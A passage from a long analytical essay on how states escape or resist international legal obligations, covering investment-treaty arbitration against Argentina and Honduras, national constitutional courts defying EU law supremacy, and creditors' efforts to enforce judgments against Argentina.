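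Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the claim hits*, tested whether Pakistan was typical. Because claims were rare, a government weighing the risk carefully would have studied those against other countries, while one that ignored the risk would react mainly when an investor sued it. The thesis version follows developing countries from 1990 and estimates how many treaties each signed before and after its first claim. It controls for foreign investment, the size of the economy, the risk to investors, the treaties already signed and anything that affected all countries in the same year, including the worldwide number of claims.

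A first claim against a country reduced the number of treaties it signed by an estimated 34 percent (a coefficient of −0.423 on a logarithmic scale). The number of treaties that came into force fell by about 17 percent, although the evidence for this was weaker. Claims against neighbouring countries had a smaller effect on signing than claims against the country itself. The drop was greater for treaties that could matter economically than for those that Poulsen calls "photo-opportunity" treaties.

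The study makes it hard to believe that most governments had read the treaties carefully, but it cannot measure how much they knew. A government also learns more from its own case than from other countries' cases, since its own case tests its own laws and officials. And a country that has just been sued may be in a crisis that would have kept it from signing new treaties anyway, though the drop came in the year of the first claim, which counts against this. More than a hundred interviews with officials and others involved support the simpler explanation that most governments had not read the treaties carefully. Some governments did weigh the costs and benefits, but Poulsen found this rare. The rest had bound themselves without knowing it, so they can hardly have been deliberately seeking credibility.

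### One crisis and opposite rulings

Argentina signed more than fifty investment treaties, most of them in the 1990s, while it was selling state companies to foreign buyers. It promised the new owners of its gas network that it would calculate their charges in dollars and raise them in line with American producer prices. The emergency law of January 2002 broke both promises. By the end of the year, the pesos a pipeline company collected were worth less than a third of its old dollar charge, but it still owed its foreign lenders dollars. Poulsen reports that by 2006 Argentina had 30 cases pending, with claims of about $17 billion, almost as much as the government's annual budget.

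Argentina's main defence was necessity. Customary international law excuses a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided the state did not help cause the danger. The treaty between Argentina and the United States also contained an exception, Article XI, for measures necessary to maintain public order or protect a country's essential security interests. American companies brought all five claims in the table under this treaty.

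| Claimant and year of award | Business in Argentina | Ruling on necessity | Award ($ million, before interest) | Result of annulment requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, 2005 | Gas pipelines | Rejected | 133.2 | Award stood |
| LG&E, 2007 | Gas distribution | Accepted for 17 months | 57.4 | Award stood |
| Enron, 2007 | Gas pipelines | Rejected | 106.2 | Largely annulled in 2010 |
| Sempra, 2007 | Gas distribution | Rejected | 128.3 | Annulled in 2010 |
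| Continental Casualty, 2008 | Insurance | Accepted for almost all measures | 2.8 | Award stood |

The CMS tribunal accepted that the crisis was severe but not that Argentina had been close to total collapse. It thought the government had other ways to respond and had contributed substantially to the crisis through its own policies. The LG&E tribunal applied the same law and treaty to much the same treatment of gas companies, but concluded that Argentina had faced extreme danger from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, the day before a presidential election. It found that a single measure for the whole economy was a legitimate response, and that LG&E had not proved that Argentina caused the crisis. Argentina therefore had to compensate the company only for its losses before and after those 17 months.

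The choice of arbitrators does not fully explain the difference. Francisco Rezek signed both the CMS and LG&E decisions. Albert Jan van den Berg signed the LG&E decision and, seven months later, the Enron award, which rejected the same plea.

Continental Casualty's case was less similar, since it had invested in an insurer that held bank deposits and government securities. The tribunal read Article XI separately from the customary rule and borrowed world trade law's test of whether the government could reasonably have used a less harmful measure. It also observed that the IMF and foreign governments had praised Argentina's earlier policies, which made it harder to blame Argentina for the crisis. Continental claimed more than $100 million and won $2.8 million, for treasury bills that Argentina had offered to exchange on very poor terms in late 2004, when the worst of the crisis was over.

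Necessity is an escape clause, and Bordo and Schwartz's conditions for a good escape clause explain why the tribunals split. Argentina's crisis was obvious, but the tribunals could not agree on whether the government had caused it. Even the IMF's evaluators, who had far more economic evidence, blamed a combination of causes, so different panels of three lawyers were unlikely to reach the same answer.

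### Eight years to a settlement

Argentina asked for annulment in most of the cases it lost. In 2007 the committee in the CMS case said the tribunal had made a manifest error of law by treating Article XI and the customary rule as if they were the same. The committee said it would have had to reconsider the award if it had been a court of appeal, but it could act only on the five grounds for annulment, so it left the $133 million in place. Three years later another committee annulled the Sempra award because that tribunal had failed to apply Article XI. The mistake was very similar to the one in CMS, but this committee classed it as an excess of powers. The Enron committee objected that the tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion about whether Argentina had alternatives without applying the legal test.

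Argentina did not pay the awards that survived. It argued that the holders had to present them to the Argentine authorities, as the winner of a domestic lawsuit would. The holders replied that the convention required the state to pay without any further step. The utilities also needed to charge more, and Argentina made new tariffs conditional on shareholders giving up their claims.

In October 2013, more than eight years after the CMS award, Argentina settled with the holders of five awards, including the CMS and Continental Casualty awards. The holders accepted about $500 million in Argentine government bonds, roughly a quarter less than Argentina owed them with interest. CMS had sold its award in 2008 to an investment company, Blue Ridge, which had no stake in Argentine gas to protect. Schelling had warned that a third party can be persuaded to settle for less than the full penalty. Even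 so, Argentina paid for conduct that it had always said was lawful. By then, the United States had suspended some of Argentina's trade preferences, and Argentina wanted to borrow abroad again.

### Leaving and what stays behind

Governments that disliked the system have left ICSID, ended investment treaties or rewritten them. Bolivia left ICSID in 2007, Ecuador in 2009, Venezuela in 2012 and Honduras in 2024. Argentina, which had the most cases, has remained a member.

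Leaving ICSID did not stop the claims. White & Case counts at least 37 against Venezuela since it gave notice, 20 against Bolivia and 16 against Ecuador. Only 22 of these 73 went to ICSID, and the rest went to other forums that the treaties allowed. Investors can also file at ICSID during the six months before a departure takes effect, and many have. Most tribunals held that an investor could accept the state's offer to arbitrate at any time in those six months, but one tribunal, in a case against Venezuela, held that the investor had to accept before the state gave notice. A committee refused to annul that ruling in 2019. Cases already under way continue after a state leaves, so in 2016, years after leaving, Ecuador agreed to pay the American oil company Occidental about $980 million to settle an ICSID award in a case filed in 2006.

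Some countries have gone further and ended their treaties. South Africa began to end its older European treaties in 2012, and India gave notice on more than fifty around 2017. But most investment treaties contain a survival clause, which protects existing investments after the treaty ends, usually for 10 to 20 years. If a treaty with a 15-year clause ended in 2020, the owner of a mine that opened in 2015 could still sue over a law passed in 2034, but a mine that opened in 2021 would have no protection. Venezuela ended its treaty with the Netherlands in 2008, but Dutch companies with older investments kept their rights until 2023.

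A survival clause addresses time inconsistency by protecting existing investors after a treaty ends. Without it, a government could wait for a company to build a mine, end the treaty and then take the mine. New investors don't need the clause, because they can see that the treaty has ended before they invest. The clause also discourages politicians from leaving, because a minister who ends a treaty has to defend the decision now, but it mostly benefits governments that take office long afterwards. The two states can cancel the clause by agreement, since the investors did not sign the treaty. In 2020, 23 EU members agreed to end the treaties among themselves, including the survival clauses, after the EU's court had found such arbitration incompatible with EU law.

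The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments in about fifty countries, has a survival clause that covers existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Western European governments had promoted the treaty in the 1990s chiefly to protect their companies in the former Soviet bloc, but Spain later faced about fifty claims for cutting its subsidies to solar and wind power. Italy left at the start of 2016. The British company Rockhopper sued in 2017 over an offshore oil concession that Italy had refused, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it €190 million. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 because one of the arbitrators had not disclosed his past legal troubles.

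France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023, mainly because they feared claims from fossil-fuel companies over climate policy, and the EU itself left in June 2025. The treaty's sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves, so investors from Britain, Switzerland or Japan with older energy projects in the EU can in principle sue until 2045. The EU and nearly all its members have declared that the clause does not apply between them, but arbitrators have often refused to accept that EU law overrides their jurisdiction.

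Most states have preferred to rewrite their treaties. India's 2016 model text requires investors to seek a remedy in local courts for five years before arbitration. The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020 ended new arbitration claims between the United States and Canada after a three-year transition. Many newer treaties also specify that ordinary, non-discriminatory regulation for health or the environment is not expropriation. Older treaties that states leave in place still apply, and an investor can sometimes use one by routing its investment through another country.

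### Ecuador and Honduras go back

Ecuador stayed out of ICSID only as long as its leaders opposed membership. President Correa had withdrawn the country and, in May 2017, days before he left office, ended its last investment treaties. His ally and successor, Moreno, left both decisions in place. Guillermo Lasso, a former banker, became president in May 2021, and Ecuador signed the convention again on 21 June. But the 2008 constitution still restricts treaties that send disputes with private investors to international arbitration, and in April 2024 about two-thirds of voters rejected a change to it. So although Ecuador is a member again, its government can't easily offer new investors the treaty protection that gave membership most of its value.

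The dispute in Honduras centred on a 2013 law that let private companies run special economic zones with their own rules, taxes and courts. An American company, Honduras Próspera, built one on the island of Roatán. In March 2021 it signed a legal stability agreement with the government, and the two sides amended it on 18 November, ten days before an election that the ruling National Party lost. The winner, Xiomara Castro, had campaigned against the zones. In April 2022 the Honduran Congress repealed the law and began to remove the zones from the constitution. Próspera filed a claim that December for about $10.7 billion, roughly two-thirds of the national budget.

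Castro's government gave ICSID notice of Honduras's withdrawal in February 2024, and the country left on 25 August. Five days later the government asked the Próspera tribunal to dismiss the case because the company had not first gone to Honduran courts. The Honduran Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in September. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected the government's objection, finding that the free-trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic did not require the company to go to local courts first, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). That agreement had remained in force throughout. Investors brought two more cases on 8 August 2024, just before Honduras left, and another in May 2025. A contract can also promise ICSID arbitration, and the state may be unable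 to withdraw such a promise alone.

Próspera then cut its claim by 85 percent. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026) puts the new figure at about $1.63 billion and reports an arbitration specialist's forecast that the award will come in 2028. The company's written argument is dated 15 October 2025, six weeks before the election that returned the National Party to power, so the reduction was not a response to the new government.

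The new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention on 6 March 2026, and it came into force for Honduras on 16 August. At the signing, he said that rejoining "does not weaken the country; it strengthens it" because investors want predictability (ICSID, 2026). But the zones that led to the largest claim were still legally void in September, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026).

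Javier Canales, a lawyer in the attorney general's office, told La Prensa (*PGR*, 2026) that leaving ICSID had weakened Honduras because the country had no part in choosing the arbitrators in some cases. But Honduras lost influence over the Próspera tribunal while it was still a member. ICSID's secretary-general chose the third arbitrator, and the tribunal was complete by 29 January 2024, almost four weeks before the government gave notice that it would leave.

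Honduras won a case for the first time on 30 September 2026. A tribunal decided by majority that it could not hear a $460 million claim by the Mexican company JLL Capital, because the treaty's investor protections excluded financial services. Infobae's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en arbitraje internacional* (2026) reports that the arbitrators did not rule on the company's accusations. Honduras won because of a treaty exception and a lawyer's objection, and it would have had both even if it had never left.

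### Chilled regulation against protection from seizure

Fifty-five organizations opposed Honduras's return to ICSID in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Honduran and international allies issue statement denouncing Honduras’ return to ICSID* (2026). They counted 14 claims worth $9.9 billion, almost a quarter of GDP, and argued that arbitration prevents governments from protecting communities and the environment. They also noted that Brazil attracts a great deal of foreign investment without having joined ICSID. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) says that rejoining increases the country's exposure. The increase is probably modest, since the treaties stayed in force during Honduras's absence and offered other forums. The main change is that Honduras will find it harder to challenge new awards in court.

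Claims of chilled regulation are hard to test because nobody keeps a list of laws that ministers decided not to propose. In one of the clearer examples, New Zealand delayed plain packaging for cigarettes while the tobacco company Philip Morris was suing Australia over a similar law, and passed its own only after the company had lost. Poulsen mentions that Panama changed its conduct in the early 1990s after the United States warned it of a possible breach of their treaty. This could be a case of chilling or of the treaty working as intended, depending on whether Panama was about to break its promise.

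Conflicting rulings make the problem worse, because a government cannot tell in advance which laws are safe. A minister who sees a one in five chance that a lawful measure will lead to a $500 million award has reason to treat it as costing $100 million. Poulsen calculates that a single award against the Czech Republic, more than $350 million with interest, equalled the state's entire health budget. But he also reports that arbitrators have often ruled for states, and that scholars see rulings becoming more consistent on several questions. National courts contradict each other too, but a higher court can usually settle the matter, and ICSID has no such court.

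Defenders of arbitration have their strongest case when a government seizes property outright. In 2007 Venezuela took over the oil projects of ConocoPhillips, and in 2019 a tribunal awarded the company more than $8 billion. The company could hardly have expected that from Venezuelan courts under President Chávez or his successor. Arbitration is also meant to keep such disputes from becoming conflicts between states, as in 1902, when Germany, Britain and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports, partly to collect debts owed to their citizens. The ICSID convention bars an investor's home government from pursuing the claim diplomatically unless the other state fails to honour the award. Argentina failed to do so, and the American trade penalty of 2012 brought the governments back into the dispute.

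Argentina's emergency law is a harder case than Venezuela's seizures because it rewrote contracts across the economy, and foreign shareholders were only some of the people who lost money. Bank depositors had relied on the same promise of one peso to the dollar, but they could sue only in Argentine courts, while the foreign owners of a gas pipeline could also seek arbitration in Washington.

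## National constitutional courts against the supremacy of EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has no police and could not fine a member state until 1993. Its rulings bind governments mainly because national judges apply them. This gives it more influence within national legal systems than an arbitration tribunal, which can order a state to pay but may leave the state's judges applying the law that led to the claim. But national judges must also uphold their own constitutions, and several constitutional courts have reserved the right to refuse to apply the Court's rulings.

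### How a court without police came to bind states

The founding treaties did not specify which law prevails when European and national law conflict. The EU court decided the question in 1964, in *Costa v ENEL*. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalized. He refused to pay a bill of about 1,900 lire (roughly $3) from ENEL, the new state monopoly, arguing that the nationalization broke the European treaty. Italy's Constitutional Court held that a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. The EU court ruled that European law prevails, reasoning that the member states had permanently limited their own powers, and that the treaty would mean little if any parliament could cancel its obligations by passing a new law. This principle is called the supremacy, or primacy, of EU law. In 1970 the EU court extended it to national constitutions,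 and in 1978 it told every national judge to set aside conflicting national law without waiting for a constitutional court or parliament to act.

A procedure called the preliminary reference brought this doctrine into national courtrooms. A judge who needs to know what EU law means can suspend a case and send a question to the EU court in Luxembourg, and a court of last resort normally must do so. The EU court answers the question, and the national judge applies the answer in deciding the case. The result is an ordinary national judgment, which the country's own officials enforce. A government that wants to defy Luxembourg therefore has to defy its own courts. National courts sent the first question in 1961 and now send more than 500 a year.

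Scholars disagree about why national judges helped a foreign court limit their own parliaments. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler argued that they gained power, since even a small-town judge could now refuse to apply a national statute. The political scientist Karen Alter stressed rivalry between courts, in which lower judges used references to the EU court to get around higher courts. Tommaso Pavone, who studied Italy, France and Germany for *The Ghostwriters* (2022), found that many judges were overworked, poorly trained in EU law and reluctant to refer questions. In his account, a small group of lawyers found suitable clients and often drafted the questions themselves. His findings count against the idea that judges were eager for power, although judges still had to agree to send the questions.

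Governments had little reason to resist at first. In Costa's case the EU court held that two of the four treaty articles he cited gave individuals no rights, and Italy kept its monopoly. Alter suggests that politicians cared about the result of each case, while the judges in Luxembourg cared about principles that would matter later.

### Supremacy by permission

The EU court treats supremacy as part of the nature of EU law. Most national constitutional courts hold that EU law applies in their country because the constitution allowed parliament to ratify the treaties, and that parliament could not give away more than the constitution allowed. Italy's Constitutional Court accepted in 1984 that ordinary judges should set aside statutes that conflict with EU law, but it kept the power to protect the constitution's fundamental principles. The two theories nearly always lead to the same result,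 because rules such as customs tariffs and food standards don't approach these limits. When the results differ, the EU court and the national court each claim the final decision, and no higher court can choose between them.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, has developed these limits furthest. In 1974 it ruled on the complaint of a grain trader who had lost a deposit of about 17,000 marks for exporting less maize than its licence covered, and who claimed that this violated its rights under the German constitution, the Basic Law. The German judges upheld the European rule but said they would keep checking such rules against German rights so long as (*solange*) the Community had no adequate catalogue of rights of its own. By 1986 the EU court had built up case law on fundamental rights. In a second decision, known as Solange II, the German judges stopped checking individual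 measures so long as that protection remained broadly equivalent to the Basic Law's.

Germany's Constitutional Court seems to have influenced the EU Court of Justice without striking down a single European measure for violating fundamental rights. Similarly, the government in Lohmann's model influences a central banker it never overrules. The German court's threat to strike down European measures can't be the whole explanation, because the EU court had begun to recognize fundamental rights in 1969, five years before the first Solange decision.

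The German court has since added two more tests.

| Test | Main decisions | What the judges ask | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | 1974, 1986 | Does the EU generally protect rights about as well as the Basic Law does? | The judges have set aside no EU measure on this ground |
| Acts beyond EU powers (*ultra vires*) | 1993, 2010 | Has an EU body clearly exceeded its powers, in a way that significantly shifts authority away from the states? | Applied in 2020 to the European Central Bank and the EU court |
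| Constitutional identity | 2009 | Does the measure touch principles that the Basic Law puts beyond amendment, such as human dignity and democracy? | Invoked in 2015 to stop an extradition to Italy that, in the judges' view, EU law did not require anyway |

Under the 2010 version of the second test, the German judges must also give the EU Court of Justice a chance to rule before they declare an EU act beyond the EU's powers.

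### Refusals in Prague, Copenhagen and Karlsruhe

The Czech Constitutional Court was the first to declare an EU court judgment beyond the EU's powers, in a dispute over pensions. After Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the seat of a person's employer determined which successor state paid the pension, so some Czechs received lower Slovak pensions. The Constitutional Court required a supplement for Czech citizens. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and referred the question to the EU court, which held in 2011 that the Czech Republic could not reserve the supplement for Czech citizens living in the country. In January 2012 the Constitutional Court rejected that judgment, reasoning that rules for migrant workers did not cover the break-up of a state. It also complained that the EU court had returned its written explanation unread. The Supreme Administrative Court then referred a second question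 but withdrew it after the authorities satisfied the claimant, and the European Commission never sued.

In 2009 the Danish company Ajos dismissed a 60-year-old employee and withheld his severance payment of three months' pay, as Danish law then allowed, because he could draw an employer-funded pension. Denmark's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the EU principle against age discrimination overrode the Danish rule, and the EU court replied that it did, even in disputes between private parties. In December 2016 the Supreme Court voted eight to one not to follow the ruling. It held that Denmark's accession law had not given force to an unwritten principle without a basis in a specific treaty article. Parliament had already changed the severance rule in 2015, so the decision affected only older severance claims.

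In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court put far more at risk when it refused to follow an EU court ruling. The European Central Bank had been buying government bonds since 2015 to raise inflation, and by 2020 its holdings under the programme exceeded €2 trillion. The EU court had approved the programme in 2018, after the German court asked it to rule. The German judges decided by seven votes to one that this ruling was incomprehensible and therefore not binding in Germany. They objected that the EU court had hardly examined whether the bank had weighed the programme's side effects, such as those on savers and house prices. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed them.

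Officials defused the conflict without either court giving way. The European Central Bank let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. Parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the German judges rejected an attempt to reopen the matter. The Commission opened an infringement case against Germany that June and closed it in December, after the government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent another such ruling. The government cannot tell the constitutional court how to rule, so the promise guaranteed very little, but it let the Commission avoid a lawsuit.

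### Poland's two rulings of 2021

In Poland the government itself sought the conflict. The Law and Justice party (PiS), in power from 2015 to 2023, had extended political control over the appointment and discipline of judges, and the EU court had ruled against parts of this. On 14 July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared that the EU court had exceeded its powers by ordering interim changes to the Polish courts. On 7 October it held that several treaty articles, as the EU court interpreted them, violated the Polish constitution, so Polish judges could not use those articles to check whether other judges held their posts lawfully. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* traces this ruling to a request from Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki. The tribunal did not refer a question to the EU court before either ruling.

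The Commission held up about €35 billion in grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. It approved Poland's spending plan in June 2022, but made payment depend on changes to the discipline of judges. PiS passed a law in early 2023 to get the money released, but the president sent the law to the Constitutional Tribunal, which struck it down that December, after PiS had lost an election. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds after Donald Tusk's new government presented a plan for restoring judicial independence, though it had not yet carried out most of the plan. The withheld money had given PiS a reason to compromise, but policy changed because voters replaced the government.

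The EU court ruled on the two Polish decisions on 18 December 2025, in case C-448/23. Tusk's government had already accepted the Commission's complaints, so nobody defended the tribunal's position. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), summarises the court's response to the tribunal's two arguments. A state cannot invoke its constitutional identity to escape values such as the rule of law, which it freely accepted on joining. A national court also cannot decide for itself that the EU has exceeded its powers, and must send a preliminary reference if it has doubts.

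The EU court also held that the Polish tribunal was not an independent court established by law. In October 2015 the outgoing parliament had elected three judges to the tribunal. In December the new parliament elected three others to the same seats, and those three took office. In 2016, eight of the fourteen judges present refused to vote on candidates for the tribunal's presidency, but the process went ahead. Diritti Comparati regrets that the EU court did not clarify whether Polish judges may now disregard the tribunal's decisions. It also accuses the Commission of inertia for waiting until the tribunal attacked primacy before challenging its independence.

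### Who obeys in Poland

In Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025), the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski argues that the primacy question is moot because nobody takes the tribunal seriously, although its 2021 rulings remain formally valid. This goes too far, since the same article reports that President Andrzej Duda referred a bill reforming the tribunal to the tribunal itself, which found the bill unconstitutional. In September 2026 the tribunal ruled that the EU court has no right to assess whether Polish judges hold valid appointments, according to Rzeczpospolita's *TK uderza w TSUE. Europejski Trybunał nie może oceniać statusu polskich sędziów* (2026). It was answering a question that a chamber of Poland's Supreme Court had sent it two years earlier, in a case about a payment. The ruling repeated a position that the EU court had condemned nine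 months before, in C-448/23.

Control of the tribunal now depends on which judges' oaths are recognised. The current lower house has elected eight judges, who would hold a majority of the fifteen seats. President Karol Nawrocki, who is close to PiS, has sworn in only three of them, according to Super Express' *Minister Żurek o Trybunale Konstytucyjnym*. The other five took their oaths in parliament, and the tribunal's president will not let them sit. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommended in October 2026 that Poland's president swear in elected judges promptly. Nawrocki replied that the Polish constitution does not refer to foreign commissions' opinions or international courts' judgments, according to RMF24's *Nawrocki*.

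If Poland fails to comply, the Commission can return to the EU court and ask for a fine. Wahl (2026) points out in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* that this would work against a government that is trying to carry out the judgment. The fine would come out of the government's budget, while the president and the tribunal's judges, who are obstructing compliance, would pay nothing.

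### Slovakia's amendment

Slovakia's refusal came from its parliament, which passed a constitutional amendment on 26 September 2025 with exactly the 90 votes it needed. Two of those votes came at the last minute from a rival party's movement, according to Steuer (2025) in *No Skyfall*. The amendment recognizes only two sexes and gives Slovak law precedence in matters of national identity, which it defines as "consisting mainly of fundamental cultural and ethical issues" (quoted in Castillo-Ortiz and Martinico, *Not only Fico*). The Commission opened an infringement case on 21 November. According to Wahl (2025) in *Slovakia under the EU's Rule-of-Law Eye*, it objected that Slovak authorities could now decide whether and how far EU law and the EU court's rulings apply.

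A marriage soon tested the government's position. Four days after the Commission's move, the EU court ruled in a Polish case that a member state must recognize a same-sex marriage that EU citizens lawfully entered into in another member state, even if it does not allow such marriages itself. Ivan Novotný and Metod Špaček married in Austria in 2020, and in August 2026 ta3's *Manželstvo slovenského páru rovnakého pohlavia rieši aj Brusel* (2026) reported that the Slovak interior ministry had refused to register their marriage. According to UA.News' *Same-sex couple challenges Slovakia’s marriage recognition refusal*, the ministry accepted the primacy of EU law but argued that it could recognize a marriage for the purposes of free movement without registering it. This is reinterpretation, the least conspicuous of the four ways out described at the start. The argument has some basis, since the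 EU court let states choose the procedure for recognition. But the court also held that the procedure must not make recognition impossible or excessively difficult.

The couple have sued. The amendment may matter little to their case, because the Slovak constitution already defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman. Steuer expects most of the amendment's provisions to remain symbolic without further legislation or sympathetic judges. In May 2026 Prime Minister Robert Fico asked parliament for legislation to stop registrars from recording same-sex marriages. TASR's *Premier Announces Regulation to Prevent Same-sex Couples from Seeking Marriage* quotes him asking why else Slovakia had amended its constitution.

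The Commission's case has moved slowly. In February 2026 it was still analysing Slovakia's reply, and in mid-October 24hod.sk's *Ústavný súd upozorňuje na medzeru v ochrane párov rovnakého pohlavia* (2026) still described the case as preliminary. The two new proceedings the Commission announced against Slovakia in November concerned environmental protection and transport, according to STVR's *EU Takes Legal Action against Slovakia over Two Violations*. The Commission succeeded faster against a law to replace the country's whistleblower office. Slovakia's Constitutional Court suspended that law before it took effect, as Pravda's *Brusel spustil konanie voči Slovensku* explains. The Commission opened a case in January 2026 and closed it by July, once the changes were gone.

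### Safety valve or exit without leaving

Some scholars see occasional refusals as a safety valve that gives a state an alternative to leaving the Union. On this view, the threat of refusal also restrains the Court of Justice, as it may have done over fundamental rights. Only Britain has ever left, so the fact that the countries above have stayed is weak evidence for this view.

The opposite reading is that refusing to accept the supremacy of EU law lets a government stop keeping its promise while its partners keep theirs. Morawiecki's government denied any plan to leave the EU, and most Poles wanted to stay. By rejecting the EU court's authority over judges, the government could stay in the single market and escape the part of membership that constrained it most.

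Under Bordo and Schwartz's test, an escape clause is believable if outsiders can observe its trigger and the government cannot fake it. This helps to distinguish a safety valve from a partial exit. The German court partly meets the standard, because it requires a clear and serious excess of power, asks the EU Court of Justice first, and does not take instructions from the government. In Poland, a tribunal with irregularly appointed members created an exception at the prime minister's request. The Slovak clause has the vaguest trigger, because almost any dispute over family law or education could count as an ethical issue. The Czech, Danish and German refusals therefore look more like a safety valve, and the Polish rulings more like a partial exit. Slovakia could go either way, depending on how its judges read the clause.

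The German constitutional court's 2020 ruling against the EU court was careful, but it seems to have encouraged less careful rulings in Poland. Morawiecki welcomed it as one of the most important in the EU's history, and supporters of the Polish rulings cited it as a precedent. Under the EU court's reasoning in C-448/23, no national court may judge the limits of EU powers, so the German ruling would be unlawful too. But the EU court has applied that reasoning only to the Polish tribunal, which it found was not independent, and the Polish government offered no defence. The Commission's settlement with Germany in 2021 suggests that it would rather not raise the same question about a court that is widely regarded as independent.

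### What the judgments leave out

Legal texts are a good record of what each court claims, but they can make disobedience look greater than it is. The German ruling against the EU court still stands, yet it never made the Bundesbank stop buying bonds. Poland's 2021 rulings remain valid on paper, but the government rejects them.

They can also exaggerate obedience. The Slovak ministry affirmed the primacy of EU law in the letter that turned the couple down. Most Polish courts could apply every EU judgment on judicial independence and still leave hundreds of disputed judges in office, because removing them requires a law that the president can veto. Quiet resistance is even harder to detect. A supreme court that expects an unwelcome answer from the EU court may decide that the law is clear and not refer the question. The EU court first found in 2018 that a state had broken the treaty because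 a national court had failed to refer a question. The state was France, and its highest administrative court had been hearing a dispute over the taxation of dividends. The Commission could take up that case only after someone complained, and litigants who never learn that EU law might have helped them are not going to complain.

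## What outside enforcers can do when a state refuses to comply

When a government openly refuses to comply, an outside enforcer needs information about what the state has done and what it owns, authority to decide what the state's promise means, officials who will carry out the ruling, assets it can reach, and a penalty worse than compliance. The state has some control over each of these.

| What the enforcer needs | Who mostly controls it |
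|---|---|
| Information | The state, which keeps the accounts and knows where its property is |
| Authority to interpret | The enforcer's judges, unless the promise falls under the state's own law |
| Officials who carry out rulings | The state at home, and other governments and private firms abroad |
| Assets within reach | The state, which chooses what to keep abroad, and foreign courts, which decide what creditors may seize |
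| A penalty worse than compliance | Whoever holds something that the state's current leaders want |

From 2007 Argentina published inflation figures that few economists believed. The IMF relies on its members for such data, and it could do little more than censure the government in 2013. Enforcers also depend on a state's officials. The International Criminal Court has no police, so it cannot execute its warrants where governments decline to make arrests. The EU can collect fines more easily because it can deduct them from what it owes a member state, as it did with Poland. But holding a state's assets does not guarantee that it will comply, as the United States found in Panama in 1988.

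### Winning a case and collecting the money

States once had complete immunity from lawsuits in foreign courts. Weidemaier and Gulati's *Sovereign Debt and the "Contracts Matter" Hypothesis* recounts how American and British courts began to abandon this rule in the later twentieth century, so a lender can now sue a foreign government over a loan. A separate rule, immunity from execution, protects most state property from seizure even after the state has lost in court.

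Under US law, a creditor can normally seize a state's property only if the state uses it for commercial activity in the United States and used it for the activity behind the claim. Hardly any government property is connected to a loan in this way. Many governments waive immunity in their bond contracts, which lets creditors seize property unrelated to the loan, but that property must still be used for commercial activity in the United States. Central bank reserves, embassies and military equipment have further protection. In 2011 a US appeals court set aside a freeze on about $100 million that Argentina's central bank held in New York.

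The same rule limits ICSID awards. Member states must enforce them, but Article 55 of the convention leaves each country's law on immunity from execution unchanged. In 2017 a tribunal ordered Argentina to pay more than $320 million for expropriating two airlines. Argentina failed to have the award annulled, and the investors passed it to a company called Titan Consortium. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a judgment enforcing it, according to *ICSID Award Enforcement Actions Filed in D.C. Federal District Court...* (2026) by King & Spalding, which represents Titan. The debt had grown to about $390 million, but the ruling only allows Titan to keep looking for property to seize. Argentina had already denied having seizable assets in another US district where Titan hoped to find them (Mealey's, *Argentina Opposes Motion To Enforce Confirmed $390M Arbitral Award* (2026)).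 In December it was still refusing to pay and was asking the US Supreme Court to review the case.

Weidemaier and Gulati describe an unpaid judgment as a limited embargo. The state has to keep its money and property out of the creditor's reach, which complicates its trade and borrowing, while the creditor risks only its legal costs. In January 2013 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, hired a private plane for a foreign tour because creditors might have seized the official one. Weidemaier and Gulati consider the threat modest, and it is weaker still for a government with little business abroad.

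### The ship in Ghana

Argentina stopped paying more than $80 billion of bonds at the end of 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered to exchange them for new bonds worth about a third as much or less, and holders of more than 90% of the debt accepted. Argentina's Congress passed the Lock Law to forbid payment to the rest. The holdouts included hedge funds that had bought the old bonds cheaply to sue for the full amount. The best known was NML Capital, part of the American fund Elliott Management.

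NML won judgments in New York and searched the world for Argentine assets to seize. On 1 October 2012 the *ARA Libertad*, a sailing ship the Argentine navy uses to train cadets, docked at Tema in Ghana. The next day NML, which said Argentina owed it $300 million, obtained a court order to hold the ship (Reuters' *GERMANY* (2012)). The Ghanaian judge accepted NML's argument that Argentina had waived immunity in the bond contract.

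Argentina took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, which unanimously ordered Ghana on 15 December 2012 to release the frigate (ITLOS, *Tribunal Orders Release of Argentine Frigate “ARA Libertad”*, 2012). The ship sailed within days. NML had found an asset and local officials willing to hold it, but it lost both because Ghana had obligations to Argentina under the law of the sea, including respect for the immunity of warships.

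### The injunction against paying other creditors

NML had more success with Argentina's 1994 promise to rank its payment obligations on the old bonds at least equally with its other foreign debt. Judge Thomas Griesa in New York ruled that Argentina broke this promise by paying the new bonds and nothing on the old ones. He ordered Argentina to pay NML and the other plaintiffs the same percentage of what they were due as it paid on the new bonds, each time it made a payment on those bonds.

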